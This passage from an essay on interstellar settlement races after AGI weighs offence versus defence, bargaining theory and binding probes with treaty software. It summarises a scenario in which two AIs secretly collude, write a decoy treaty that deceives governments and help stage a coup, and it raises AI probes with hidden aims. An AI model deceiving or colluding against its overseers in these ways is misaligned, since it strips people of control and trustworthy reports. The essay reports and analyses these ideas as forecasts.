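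Another objection is to Millidge's idea of sheltering behind a black hole. The critique is right that this would be a bad place to hide, because black holes bend light around themselves and can focus it on whatever is behind them, but the defence doesn't depend on it. The critique is also right that scattered habitats give off as much waste heat as crowded ones, so a telescope could find them. They are safe even if seen, because nobody can predict where they will be five million years later.

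Two of the critique's other objections fail. Signals between emitters spread across a galaxy are too slow to coordinate them during a battle, but an attacker with millions of years to prepare can set a firing schedule beforehand. The critique's suggestion that an attacker needs only to predict where targets will be is true of stars, but Millidge already concedes those.

The best objection is to the assumption that the two sides are equal. The critique's charge of circularity is too harsh, because comparing equals is a sensible way to find out whether attack or defence has the advantage. But a defensive advantage protects a galaxy only against rivals whose superiority is smaller than that advantage, and Millidge never says how large it is. A commenter on Wiblin's piece pointed out that a civilisation a billion years older might have enough energy to send more projectiles than the defender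 could handle. If defence had a 20:1 advantage, an attacker with a hundred times the defender's resources could still win.

Other readers said that Millidge had scaled up the technology of the 2020s. One of them argued that early aircraft designers made a similar mistake when they expected planes to behave like boats in the air. This is a fair reason for doubt, though it is hard to tell whether unknown technology would favour attackers or defenders. Wormholes, for example, would let an attacker send reinforcements through a single surviving probe, but would let the defender move its own forces just as quickly. An engine that braked without a visible exhaust would clearly help attackers. Undiscovered physics could also overturn the light-speed limit, and all of the geometry of who can reach what depends on that limit.

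Defence might also require a civilisation to use its stars less efficiently. One forum commenter, who thought defence-dominance about 80% likely, worried that the most efficient structures might be too big to dodge attacks, so a civilisation that wanted to be safe would have to give them up. The commenter also worried about weapons that start chain reactions, such as a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. A conqueror would gain no resources from such a collapse, but it might appeal to someone who wanted to make a threat.

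### Two small outposts at the same star

Many people assume the opposite of what Millidge found. *Fireside Friday* (2020), a post on a military history blog, remarks on how confident fans of realistic science fiction are that ships would fight at extreme range with weapons so accurate that no real defence exists. The table of straying targets shows how both views could be right. A target with a small engine is almost impossible to hit across millions of light years, but within a single star system it can move only about a kilometre before the beam arrives.

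A follower from Earth would be fighting at the shorter range if its probe reached the same star as the leader's. Neither side would have anything like a galaxy behind it. With a one-year margin, the leader has one outpost that has been growing for a year, and the follower has one that has just landed. If both industries double at the same rate, the leader's is larger by

ratio = 2^(margin / doubling time)

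A one-year margin makes the leader's industry 1.15 times as large as the follower's if industry doubles every five years, and about 4,000 times as large if it doubles every month. The table assumes that both sides land Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. Its last two columns show the margin the leader would need for its industry to be 5 or 20 times as large as the follower's.

| Doubling time | Leader's industry when the follower lands a year later | Leader's size relative to follower | Margin for a fivefold advantage | Margin for a twentyfold advantage |
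|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 34 grams | 1.15 times | 11.6 years | 21.6 years |
| 1 year | 60 grams | 2 times | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |
| 8 months | 85 grams | 2.8 times | 1.5 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 month | 123 kg | 4,096 times | 2.3 months | 4.3 months |
| 1 week | 135 billion tons | 4.5 quadrillion times | 16 days | 30 days |

The fivefold and twentyfold figures come from Stone, who guesses that the balance between two stars with Dyson swarms is between 1:5 and 1:20 in favour of defence (5:1 to 20:1 in Goodman's notation). At 1:5, a defender could hold out against an attacker's whole swarm with a fifth of its own, if their stars were the same size. Stone's reasons resemble Millidge's. A defender can react at once with nearby resources, and can often rebuild with fewer resources than the attacker uses to bombard it. An attacker a hundred light years away would have to wait a century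 to find out whether its strike had worked, and would then have to occupy the star and hold it against any ships the defender had kept outside the system. These reasons support an advantage for defence, but the numbers are only Stone's opinion.

They also apply only to developed stars. Stone divides the settlement of a star system into stages. For perhaps the first 20 years, a party would have no Dyson swarm and probably no defensive debris clouds. Combat would strongly favour the attacker, but the result would probably be close, depending on each side's strength. A first Dyson swarm would then shift the balance to the defender. After at least another century, the party would start taking apart the star, which would free it from depending on any one place.

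Growing from 30 grams to a thousandth of a full swarm takes 72 doublings, so Stone's 20 years imply a doubling time of a little over three months. At that rate, a one-year lead would make the leader about twelve times as large as the follower. This would be enough to evict the follower if that took five times the follower's strength, but not if it took twenty times. With the yearly doubling that Binder estimated for robot industry on Earth, the same lead would make the leader only twice as large, and it would need to strike first.

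The follower can make up some of the difference by sending a heavier replicator. If the machinery doubles every month, starting with 123 kilograms of it would cancel the leader's one-year head start. Launch energy rises in proportion to mass, so with Armstrong and Sandberg's lightest design, which carries no braking rocket, the heavier replicator would raise the energy needed to reach every galaxy from 24 minutes of the Sun's output to 68 days. With fusion brakes, the launches would take almost three years of the Sun's output, and the leader would get further ahead in that time. A follower in that position would do better to target fewer galaxies.

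The follower could also send one probe to land and another to hit the leader's outpost without slowing down. At 99% of light speed, a one-kilogram probe carries as much energy as 130 megatons of TNT, more than twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. The leader's outpost might survive because it is hard to find, but the leader would have the same trouble finding the follower. Millidge's description of braking as a giant beacon applies to large fleets facing a galaxy full of telescopes. The 15 tons of fusion fuel needed to stop a 30-gram replicator would release at most 10¹⁹ joules. If the rocket burned for a year and shone equally in all directions, it would be more than a million times too faint to see with the naked eye from one light day away. An outpost weighing 123 kilograms might not have a telescope good enough to spot it.

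### What Earth orbit can teach

Many writers on orbital warfare think attackers have the advantage. Goodman, a US Space Force major, notes that the latest GPS satellites cost about $497 million each, so the minimum constellation of 24 costs $11.9 billion. Researchers have jammed a drone's GPS at close range with a $420 radio, and extending the range would take amplifiers costing tens of thousands of dollars. In 2008, the United States spent $40–60 million to shoot down one of its own satellites, which had cost hundreds of millions. Goodman also thinks that cheaper launches, refuelling in orbit and better tracking all help attackers.

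He defines the balance as the cost of attacking compared with the cost of a successful defence, but his examples compare the cost of attacking with the price of the target. Shooting down an expensive satellite with a cheap missile shows that satellites are fragile, but not how much it would cost to protect one. He also uses "offence-dominant" loosely, to describe a situation in which attack is easier than usual but perhaps still harder than defence.

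Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that a defender in orbit cannot fight close to its supplies, hide, or dig in as it could on Earth, and that advancing does not wear down an attacker the way it does on land. Kleitz recommends defending by counterattacking at once. The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* rejects the idea that exposed satellites make attack the stronger form of war, and blames that idea for an underdeveloped American space strategy.

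Little of the case for attack applies to mature galaxies. A defender there has local industry, can scatter into an enormous volume, and can surround itself with dust and lasers, so it has everything that Kleitz says a satellite lacks. Goodman's own principles support this, since he accepts that long distances and good hiding places favour defence.

The case applies much better to a star that two probes have just reached. A new outpost's solar collectors are few, exposed and on predictable orbits, and an enemy in the same system is only light minutes away. But an outpost can replace its own losses, which satellites can't. A missile aimed at a satellite also has a whole country's industry behind it, and neither outpost has that. On balance, the orbital literature supports Stone's guess that attack has the edge in the early years, but it offers little evidence about who would win.

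### Landing somewhere else in the galaxy

A follower would usually do better to avoid this fight. A galaxy like the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and a follower can pick one at random. Suppose the leader lands at one star, the follower lands a year later at another star ten light years away, and both industries grow on the same schedule. The leader finishes a weapon and fires it when its settlement is 20 years old and the follower's is 19. The shot takes at least ten years to arrive, so by then the follower's settlement is at least 29 years old and has had at least nine more years to grow than the leader's had when it fired.

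The same is true at any age and for any doubling time. If the distance between the two landings in light years is greater than the margin in years, any weapon the leader sends will arrive after the follower has passed the stage at which the leader launched it. Neighbouring stars are usually several light years apart, so a leader with a one-year margin could not hit a follower at another star before the follower reached that stage. Even in a galaxy so distant that cosmic expansion has stretched the margin to six years, only about four other stars would be close enough.

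Both parties would then spread outwards from their landing sites and divide the galaxy roughly in half. If dislodging the follower takes five times its strength, a leader with about as many stars can't do it, so the division would last. Even if attack took fewer resources than defence, the leader's extra year would help it little in a war between two halves of a galaxy. Millidge expects short early wars in galaxies that two colonisers reach at about the same time, and he doesn't claim the first to arrive would win them.

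Wiblin's conclusion therefore holds for rivals that arrive after a galaxy is full. Crossing the Milky Way takes at least 100,000 years, so aliens that arrived a few million years after us would probably be too late. A follower from Earth a year behind the leader would not be too late, unless the leader had sent a probe to nearly every star.

A galaxy shared by two parties would be dangerous because their frontier would run between neighbouring stars, where the light delay is only a few years and dodging is much harder than it is between galaxies. Stone expects every star system to need constant surveillance and a protective field of debris, even if defence takes few resources, because a system without them could fall to a laser attack without warning. Dyson swarms would be the easiest targets, and both sides would depend on them for at least the first century.

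## Could the follower bargain for a share?

Dividing the galaxies by agreement would spare both sides a race and any fights that followed. The follower could get far more from a bargain than from losing a race, but only if it has something the leader wants or fears. Most of what it could offer or threaten loses its value once the leader's probes depart.

### Before launch and after it

Until launch, everything the leader owns is on Earth or near the Sun, where the follower's missiles, spies and hackers can reach it. Even if industry doubles every month, the leader needs more than four years to build a full Dyson swarm. For much of that time, one successful attack could set it back by more than its whole AGI lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect other countries to be more likely to step in "while they were still able to" if a grab for space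 resources clearly broke international law. According to the forum post *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, countries might also sabotage each other's AGI projects for fear that the other side would dominate them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and others think this could lead to "mutually assured AI malfunction", a counterpart to nuclear deterrence.

The follower can also trade for a share. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill points out that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control steps in chipmaking that nobody else could quickly take over. He thinks this would give them a lot of bargaining power early on, when chips limit how fast AI improves. That power would fade once the leader's robots could build the chipmaking machines it lacked, so a country that wants galaxies in return for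 chips has to negotiate before then.

After launch, the follower can still destroy the leader's cities but not the probes. Threatening the cities can win the follower galaxies only if the leader can still give some away. A probe in flight may not have the fuel to turn back, but the leader could radio it new orders to leave its target galaxy alone or hand over half.

The leader therefore has to decide before launch whether its probes will accept later orders. If they will, the follower can threaten the leader's home to force a change of orders, or try to forge orders itself. A leader that expects this can send probes that ignore all messages. The follower could then take revenge, but it could no longer gain anything beyond Earth.

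To get a share, the follower would have to make its threat of revenge credible in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could let a country commit itself irrevocably to retaliate, even if that would hurt the country too. They also warn that blackmail favours the callous, because a group that values many lives, including its own, can't convincingly threaten to end them.

The time for bargaining could be short. MacAskill guesses that large-scale space settlement will happen perhaps only a few years after people realise it is coming.

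### The deals that beat fighting

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave what is now the standard account of why states go to war when they could bargain instead. War destroys things, so if two sides agree on who would probably win, there is always some division of the prize that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked what stops them from finding it.

Suppose the leader would win 90% of the reachable universe in a fight, and that fighting would cost each side the equivalent of a tenth of it. The leader would end up with 80% and the follower with nothing. Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that gave the leader between 80% and 100%. In general, a deal works if

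p − c₁ < leader's share < p + c₂

where p is the share the leader would win by fighting, and c₁ and c₂ are what the fight would cost the leader and the follower.

The theory doesn't determine where in that range they will settle. The middle is 90%, which would leave the follower two billion galaxies. But the follower can be sure only of what it could get by fighting, which in this example is nothing. The leader could demand everything, knowing that the follower would gain nothing by refusing.

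A cautious leader might still give the follower a share. If there is a 1% chance that a follower left with nothing would fight out of anger, and the fight would cut the leader's share from 100% to 80%, the leader loses an average of 0.2% of the reachable universe, or 40 million galaxies. It would gain by giving up anything less than that to remove the risk.

The size of the range depends mostly on how many galaxies the two sides would lose by fighting. A war that delayed both sides' launches by a thousand years would put only a few thousand of the 20 billion galaxies out of reach. A party that cared only about galaxies would hardly mind such a war unless it might lose or nobody might survive, but a government that cared about its citizens would mind very much. The table shows how the range changes with the assumptions. In every row except the last, both sides agree that the leader would win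 90% of whatever remains after the fight.

| Situation | Least the leader would accept | Most the follower would let it have |
|---|---|---|
| A fight costs each side 10% | 80% | 100% |
| A fight costs each side 1% | 89% | 91% |
| A fight has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and no other cost | 81% | 91% |
| A fight costs each side 10%, and each hates the rival's having a galaxy as much as it likes having one itself | 85% | 95% |
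| A fight costs each side 10%, and the follower thinks the leader would win only 60% | 80% | 70% (no deal) |

The last row is one of Fearon's reasons for war. Each side has secrets about its strength and a motive to exaggerate, so both can be optimistic about their chances. Rivals in AI would have many such secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the two sides could send AI negotiators, which would share everything with each other, report only the agreed deal and forget the rest.

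Fearon also considered prizes that nobody can divide, such as a throne. That is not an obstacle to a bargain here, because 20 billion galaxies are easy to divide.

### A leader about to get much stronger

The hardest problem for a follower is that the leader may not keep a deal once it no longer has to. Suppose the leader would win 60% of the prize in a fight this year, but its AI will soon give it weapons that raise this to 95%. Each side would also lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. If the follower strikes now, it gets 40% minus that 10%, or 30%. If it waits, the leader can get 85% by fighting and will refuse any deal that gives it less. That leaves the follower at most 15%, so it does better to strike now.

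Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the leader between 50% and 70%, if it were signed now and kept. But the leader would gain by breaking that deal next year, and the follower knows it. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Robert Powell, another political scientist, later argued that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several causes of war that scholars had treated as separate.

In this model, the follower strikes if the coming jump in the leader's share is larger than both sides' combined costs of fighting. Here the jump is 35 points and the costs are 20, so the follower strikes. The leader gets 50% of the prize from the war, but it could keep up to 70% without one if it were able to make a binding promise to limit its future share.

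The size of the jump depends on how fast industry grows. As a crude guide, suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to the size of its industry, and that the two sides start level. If industry doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's industry 1.4 times as large as the follower's and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 59%. If industry doubles every month, the leader's industry becomes 64 times as large and its chance rises to 98%. With fighting costs of 20 points, the follower would accept the 9-point shift but strike to prevent the 48-point one. Faster growth therefore makes an AGI lead of months both more valuable to the leader and more likely to provoke an attack.

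*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a similar argument about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, rivals would see an American project as a threat to their existence, especially if it could disable their nuclear deterrents. Those rivals might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they might win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumption of a decisive advantage, without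 defending it, to show that the case for racing undermines itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about China, which might use force while it still could to stop the United States from pulling away.

Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful about cooperation because they think the race is a trust dilemma. Each state would rather that nobody raced and will race only if it expects the other to, so being able to check on each other would solve the problem. Their argument rests partly on the danger that a state racing to superintelligence could lose control of it, but that danger would have passed by the time a leader was ready to launch probes. A leader sure that its rival was holding back would still gain by launching, which makes the launch more like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. MacAskill expects rivals to overcome the prisoner's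 dilemma in AI development because it repeats, so each side can respond to the other's cheating in the next round. This wouldn't work for a launch, because the fleet would win before the rival could respond.

Slowing AI development might make the leader's jump less dangerous. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions and superintelligence arrives in 2040, according to the forum post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

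A slower jump doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the leader will still have a 95% share in ten years, the follower still has to choose between 30% now and 15% later. In ordinary disputes, a rising power can keep its rival patient by making slightly larger concessions each year. But the leader can't hand over a galaxy before launch, so it could offer only things on Earth or around the Sun. A slowdown therefore helps mainly if the follower uses the time to catch up, or if the two sides use it to build a way to enforce a deal. The AI Futures plan aims to spread the technology's power widely, which would make the jump itself smaller.

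### What a concession would cost

The best reason to expect a deal is that a tiny share of the universe is still enormous. A deal that left the leader with 99% of the reachable galaxies would give the follower 200 million of them by Ord's count of 20 billion, or 100 million by MacAskill and Moorhouse's count of 10 billion. Each galaxy has around 100 billion stars.

A leader would easily give up that much if it had diminishing returns to galaxies, as people do for most things they want for themselves. Suppose its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of the number of galaxies it holds, so that going from one to ten adds as much as going from a billion to ten billion. If one galaxy gives it zero satisfaction, then 200 million galaxies, or 1% of the total, give it 81% as much satisfaction as all 20 billion. This leader would take a certain 1% of the galaxies over a gamble with an 80% chance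 of getting all of them and a 20% chance of getting only one.

MacAskill uses the same odds to argue that the United States should want to share. He would much rather have a guaranteed four-fifths of an enormous pie than a four-in-five chance of getting all of it. Anyone who values each additional galaxy less than the last would have the same preference, but a party that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both kinds of party can have reason to share, because if cooperation makes disaster less likely, a smaller share of what survives can be worth more than a good chance of winning a destructive contest.

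The two sides could also negotiate for a century and lose only a few hundred galaxies. A leader who says it can't wait is worried about its rival rather than about losing galaxies.

Some aims don't have diminishing returns. A party that wants as much as possible of something, such as happy lives, gets a hundred times as much of it from a hundred times as many galaxies. MacAskill asks whether wealth will make such aims more common among the powerful, since people who already have all they want for themselves may have only their ideals left to spend on.

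Such aims make the leader a harder bargainer but don't rule out a deal. The 80% to 100% range above was calculated for two parties who value every galaxy equally. If only one party's aims scale with resources, a deal gets easier, because the other party can keep the Earth and a few million galaxies and give up the rest.

A party that wants its rival to have nothing is a bigger obstacle. With fighting costs of a tenth each, the table shows that the range of possible deals shrinks from 20 points to 10 if each side minds the other's galaxies as much as it values its own, and to two if each minds them nine times as much. The range never closes, since fighting still costs something, but the jump in the leader's power that would make the follower attack shrinks by the same amounts.

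Parties like this are easy to imagine, such as Davidson's bloc that outgrows its rivals for ideological reasons. In the same essay for Forethought, he suggests that the leader might get rivals to accept a land grab in space by credibly committing to respect their sovereignty on Earth. That could satisfy a country that wanted to be left alone, but not one that wanted galaxies or found a universe run on the leader's principles intolerable.

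### Binding probes beyond recall

Treaties between countries last partly because each side can punish the other for breaking them. If someone broke a treaty in Andromeda, the news would take 2.5 million years to reach us, and our response would take at least as long to get there. After about 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut clusters of galaxies off from one another, and punishment between them will be impossible even in principle. Sandberg warns that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so bad ground rules, or none, could lead to great waste once the parties lose contact. He thinks most of the value of resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them up too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

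Sandberg also cites "Outrunning the Law", a 2015 chapter he wrote with Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, for the point that one group can escape another forever by settling beyond its horizon. He adds that even a slower group can do this with a big enough head start. Rivals from Earth would have few places to escape to, because a party that launches a year early at the same speed puts only about three galaxies permanently out of the other's reach. An enforcer could reach all the rest, but if it waited for evidence of a violation before setting out, it would arrive millions or billions of years too late to prevent it.

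The probes would therefore have to carry the treaty with them. The simplest way is to build its terms into the AI that runs each probe, including which galaxies to settle and which to leave alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe some of the technology this would need. A regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI and replace its workforce with fresh copies of that AI, and "treaty bots" could enforce an agreement between two parties who don't trust each other. They note that such an agreement could last indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it. It is unclear whether the copies would follow their instructions for billions of years.

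Probes that ignore later messages would help make a bargain binding. The leader might build such probes to protect itself from blackmail, but if the two sides wrote the instructions together, neither could change them after launch.

The follower also has to be sure that the probes carry only the agreed instructions. An appendix to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how the United States and China might check on each other's AI. Each could register all its advanced chips with the other and seal each chip in a secure box with a device that reports what the chip is running. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could work if both sides helped design the devices, supervised their installation and allowed regular inspections. Each would assume that the other had hidden some data centres, but a little cheating would be tolerable because a small secret site could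 not compete with the large ones in AI research.

Probes are different, because one that gets through can settle a whole galaxy. Nobody could hide a campaign aimed at every galaxy, but a party that secretly launched a thousand probes could take up to a thousand galaxies it had agreed not to touch. That would be a trivial loss out of 20 billion, so inspectors would mainly need to catch large launches.

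The two sides could need much less trust if they launched together and divided the sky. For example, the follower could get 10% of the galaxies, in a cone that reaches 37 degrees from its central line, and the leader could get the rest. Inspectors can see which way a launcher points. If a probe in flight can turn by only about one degree, a cheating leader could divert its probes to at most a twentieth of the follower's galaxies. To reach the others, the probes would have to stop at one of the leader's galaxies, build a launcher and start again. At equal speed, they would arrive after the follower's probes, which would have left on the same day and flown straight there. This division would also keep the two sides' settlements millions of light years apart, where defence is easiest.

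This plan still fails if the leader stops the follower's fleet on launch day. The two sides could reduce that risk by taking turns launching many small batches, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped cooperating. They would also have to launch their probes at the same speed, since a few percent more energy could let one side's probes overtake the other's.

### Existing rules and proposals

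According to the *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or other celestial bodies by use, occupation or any other means. It also makes states responsible for supervising their companies in space. A leader that declared a galaxy to be national territory would break the treaty.

If a leader only used the galaxy, without claiming sovereignty over it, its legal position would be less certain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Homesteading the Final Frontier* says many people think the Outer Space Treaty implicitly prohibits private property in space, but that it could also be read as prohibiting only declarations of national sovereignty. According to New Space Economy, the United States, Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws that let companies extract resources in space, and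 the American law says that it asserts no sovereignty. The 1979 Moon Agreement would have set up an international regime for such resources, but the major space powers did not join. Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025) says that no global body has clear authority over space resources, and that Russia and China defend space as common property against the Western approach.

The treaty lets any member leave on a year's notice. That requirement would hardly hold back a leader with a fleet ready to launch, so the treaty mainly helps other countries know when to object.

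MacAskill expects a rule of "seizers keepers" by default, under which whoever grabs the resources keeps them indefinitely. He would rather delay the decision. Governments could ban some uses of space resources, require approval from many countries, or sign non-binding agreements like the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon. These rules could take effect only if an intelligence explosion began or if the space economy grew to 1% of the size of Earth's. If industry in space then doubled every month, it would grow from 1% of the size of today's world economy to 100% in under seven months, so the rules would have to be fully negotiated long before the trigger.

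His most practical idea is for any new space law or treaty to include a clause requiring international agreement for travel or ownership claims beyond the solar system. Another version would allow such travel only for science. He thinks the clause could pass without much resistance, because people who work on space policy consider rapid expansion so unlikely that they barely discuss it.

He admits he has no good answer to how the galaxies should be divided. An equal share for every person sounds fair, but he asks whether that includes future generations and digital minds, and what to do about people who don't care about distant stars. He suggests that big new agreements should expire unless the parties renew them, and cites Intelsat, the international satellite project. Intelsat began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and its members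 started negotiating permanent ones five years later. That could work for a ban on launching, but not for a division of the galaxies, because a probe launched with sealed instructions would keep following them after the agreement expired. Like the Outer Space Treaty, his proposals depend on rivals who are willing and able to act before the leader launches.

Kokotajlo and colleagues described a full bargain over space in one of the two endings of *AI 2027*. In July 2028, the leading American AI, Safer-4, is stronger than its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 secretly admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and wants to gather resources among the stars forever. The two AIs agree that Safer-4 will get the property rights to "most of the resources in space" and the Chinese side will get the rest, though the scenario gives no exact percentages. DeepCent-2 will also help overthrow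 the Chinese government in return for a few percent more.

Neither AI trusts the other to keep a treaty, so they design a third AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to enforce it. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that can run only Consensus-1. They think they are carrying out an ordinary peace treaty, which the AIs wrote as a decoy, though Safer-4 tells the White House the truth. The two sides swap their chips gradually and at the same pace, so neither can gain by backing out. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most chips on both sides run Consensus-1, a country that wanted to attack the other would first have to win a civil war.

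This deal follows the theory closely. The weaker party bargains while it can still do damage, and the stronger one accepts limits it can't later remove. But the follower's share goes to the Chinese government's AI, while the government itself gets none of the galaxies and loses power in a coup in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues also don't explain how Consensus-1 would control settlements in other galaxies, where new chips made on Earth would not reach. They call the scenario a forecast, not a recommendation, and say its assumptions about making AI safe are optimistic.

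AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which three American companies are only a month apart in AI development. According to one reader's comment on the LessWrong post of the same name, under the scenario's treaty Consensus-1 would limit one AI to 25% of space resources and another to 50%, with the rest left for people to distribute.

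It is unclear whether any AI agreement or dialogue between governments in 2026 mentions space resources. Experts on AI cooperation between the U.S. and China mostly focus on other issues. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, an essay collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues from Tsinghua University in Beijing, covers AI safety, paths to AGI, military uses and disinformation. The slowdown plan that Axios reported is meant to address loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment.

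## Would the winner's holdings stay in the winner's hands?

A probe would take at least two and a half million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and most of the reachable galaxies are thousands of times farther away. No state has lasted more than a few thousand years. Whoever wins the race on Earth will probably not exist, in any form we would recognise, when most of the probes land. Whether the galaxies still belong to the winner depends on what the probes and their descendants do after that.

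### Whose aims do the probes carry?

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers several kinds of winner, including a country, a company, an alliance and a world government. He thinks the values they fix in place matter much more than which of them survives.

Launching first secures galaxies for the aims written into the probes' software, which may not be those of the party that led. A government could seize a company's project in the years between AGI and launch. An engineer with access to the final software could add a few lines that favour his friends. If the AI that designs the probes has aims of its own that its makers haven't noticed, the leading country ends up with as little of the universe as the follower.

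Hidden instructions in software can be very hard to find. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Guive Assadi from the Center for the Governance of AI, describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for an imaginary disarmament treaty to tell inspectors whether an object was a real warhead. The entrants tried to make it give false results in a way that expert readers of the code would miss. The winning program changed how many bytes of each measurement it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A probe's software would be far longer, and much of it might be a neural network that nobody can read line by line.

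If the leader does control the software, MacAskill thinks it could make its aims last with loyal AI copies like those that could enforce a treaty. The leader would train an AGI to understand and enforce a written constitution, and would keep reloading the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The regime would also design most of the beings living under it, and could make them approve of it.

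Random copying errors would hardly threaten this scheme. A 256-bit checksum, a short code that computers use to detect damaged data, misses a random error about once in 10⁷⁷ times. If machines at all 10²² stars in the reachable universe each checked a damaged copy every second for 100 billion years, the chance that even one error went undetected would be less than one in 10³⁶.

A flaw in the original is a greater danger, because the same machinery would preserve it forever. The constitution would also have to cover situations its authors never imagined, and two faithful copies in different galaxies could interpret it differently. Any radio message sent to settle the question would take millions of years to arrive.

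The probes' aims could be fixed long before launch. MacAskill suggests that a government secure for ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, whoever holds power in the first decade after AGI may decide what the probes will aim to do.

Probes with sealed instructions, like those that could make a treaty binding, keep the aims they were launched with. MacAskill also imagines probes that carry an AGI and tiny robots, build radio telescopes when they arrive and wait for further orders. Galaxies settled that way would belong to whoever controlled the transmitter at home, so the leader could lose them in a coup a million years after winning them.

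### A frontier with nobody in charge

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models space settlement when nobody can give the settlers orders. Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. Colonists send "seeds" to an oasis, grow there and send out more seeds, for many generations. He assumes that colonies differ in their values and act independently. Nobody can enforce property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, so later ships are no better than earlier ones.

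On these assumptions, the colonists don't have to care about speed for speed to take over. Whoever happens to spread fastest fills the front of the expansion, and everyone else ends up behind them. Each colony's expected number of surviving offspring is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered, C is the cost of one seed and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Hanson shows that at the very front, G settles at one. If colonies there left two survivors on average, some could launch earlier or aim farther, still leave slightly more than one, and pull ahead. Their descendants would become the new front, and the same thing would happen again until nobody had anything left to give up. A colony at the front therefore turns everything it can use quickly into seeds, and gets a single new colony in return.

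A colony may put enormous resources into each seed. If one seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the death rate per light year raises that to one in a million, so the colony would use up to a million times as many resources to build each tougher seed.

Small delays matter because colonists repeat them at every stop. Suppose seeds fly 100 light years at 90% of light speed, which takes 111 years, and then spend 40 years building before the next launch. At that pace, the frontier moves at 66% of light speed. Colonists who spend one extra year at each stop on something they enjoy will finish crossing the Milky Way a thousand years behind rivals who don't, and those rivals will already have taken the stars ahead of them.

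Those who fall behind keep their ancestors' habits and hurry after the front. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists use up whatever supports fast growth and leave most of the starlight and stellar mass, because collecting those takes too long. Hanson suggested that such a wave might already have passed our part of the galaxy without our noticing. A slower wave could later use what was left, though it would reach less territory. At 79% of the first wave's speed, it would cover about half the volume.

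If Hanson's model applied to a race that began on Earth, the leader's probes would take the galaxies, and the leader's descendants would then use them up racing one another.

### When home loses control

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a 2008 book chapter about our descendants a million years from now, Hanson suggests that home could lose control of its settlers as its progress slows. While industry and technology near Earth are still improving quickly, home can send a richer and better-armed fleet after anyone who breaks the rules. Once that growth slows, later fleets have no such advantage, and a frontier moving at a large fraction of light speed is very hard to catch. A leader that wanted obedient settlers would have to make them all alike before they left and keep them that way. Hanson's extreme example is a central government that enforces one standard personality for a million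 years.

The chapter also makes the wildfire look less destructive. Hanson assumes, as Millidge later argued for whole galaxies, that defending a developed settlement takes far fewer resources than conquering it. A few colonists who stop racing can then develop their own star, hold it indefinitely and resettle the abandoned stars nearby. The race selects only weakly against leaving colonists behind, since leaving a few takes a tiny fraction of a colony's resources. Long after the front has passed, a region belongs to the descendants of whichever front-runners left some colonists there. Hanson thinks the character of those colonists could be fairly arbitrary.

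On this account, the leader's aims last only where the fastest settlers happen to keep them. Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants, but he didn't claim that this outcome was likely.

### Few generations and cheap speed

Sandberg replied that Hanson's model depends on short hops, which take many generations and so give selection plenty of time to work. Hanson's 2008 chapter assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light years in one trip, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg's probes cross billions. If each probe that lands in a galaxy sends out a thousand more, and each of those does the same, four rounds are enough to reach a hundred billion stars. Every star would then be only five generations from Earth, while hops of 100 light years would take a thousand generations to cross the Milky Way. Within fifty generations, even probes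 that stopped to refuel every billion years would cover about 95% of the distance they could ever travel.

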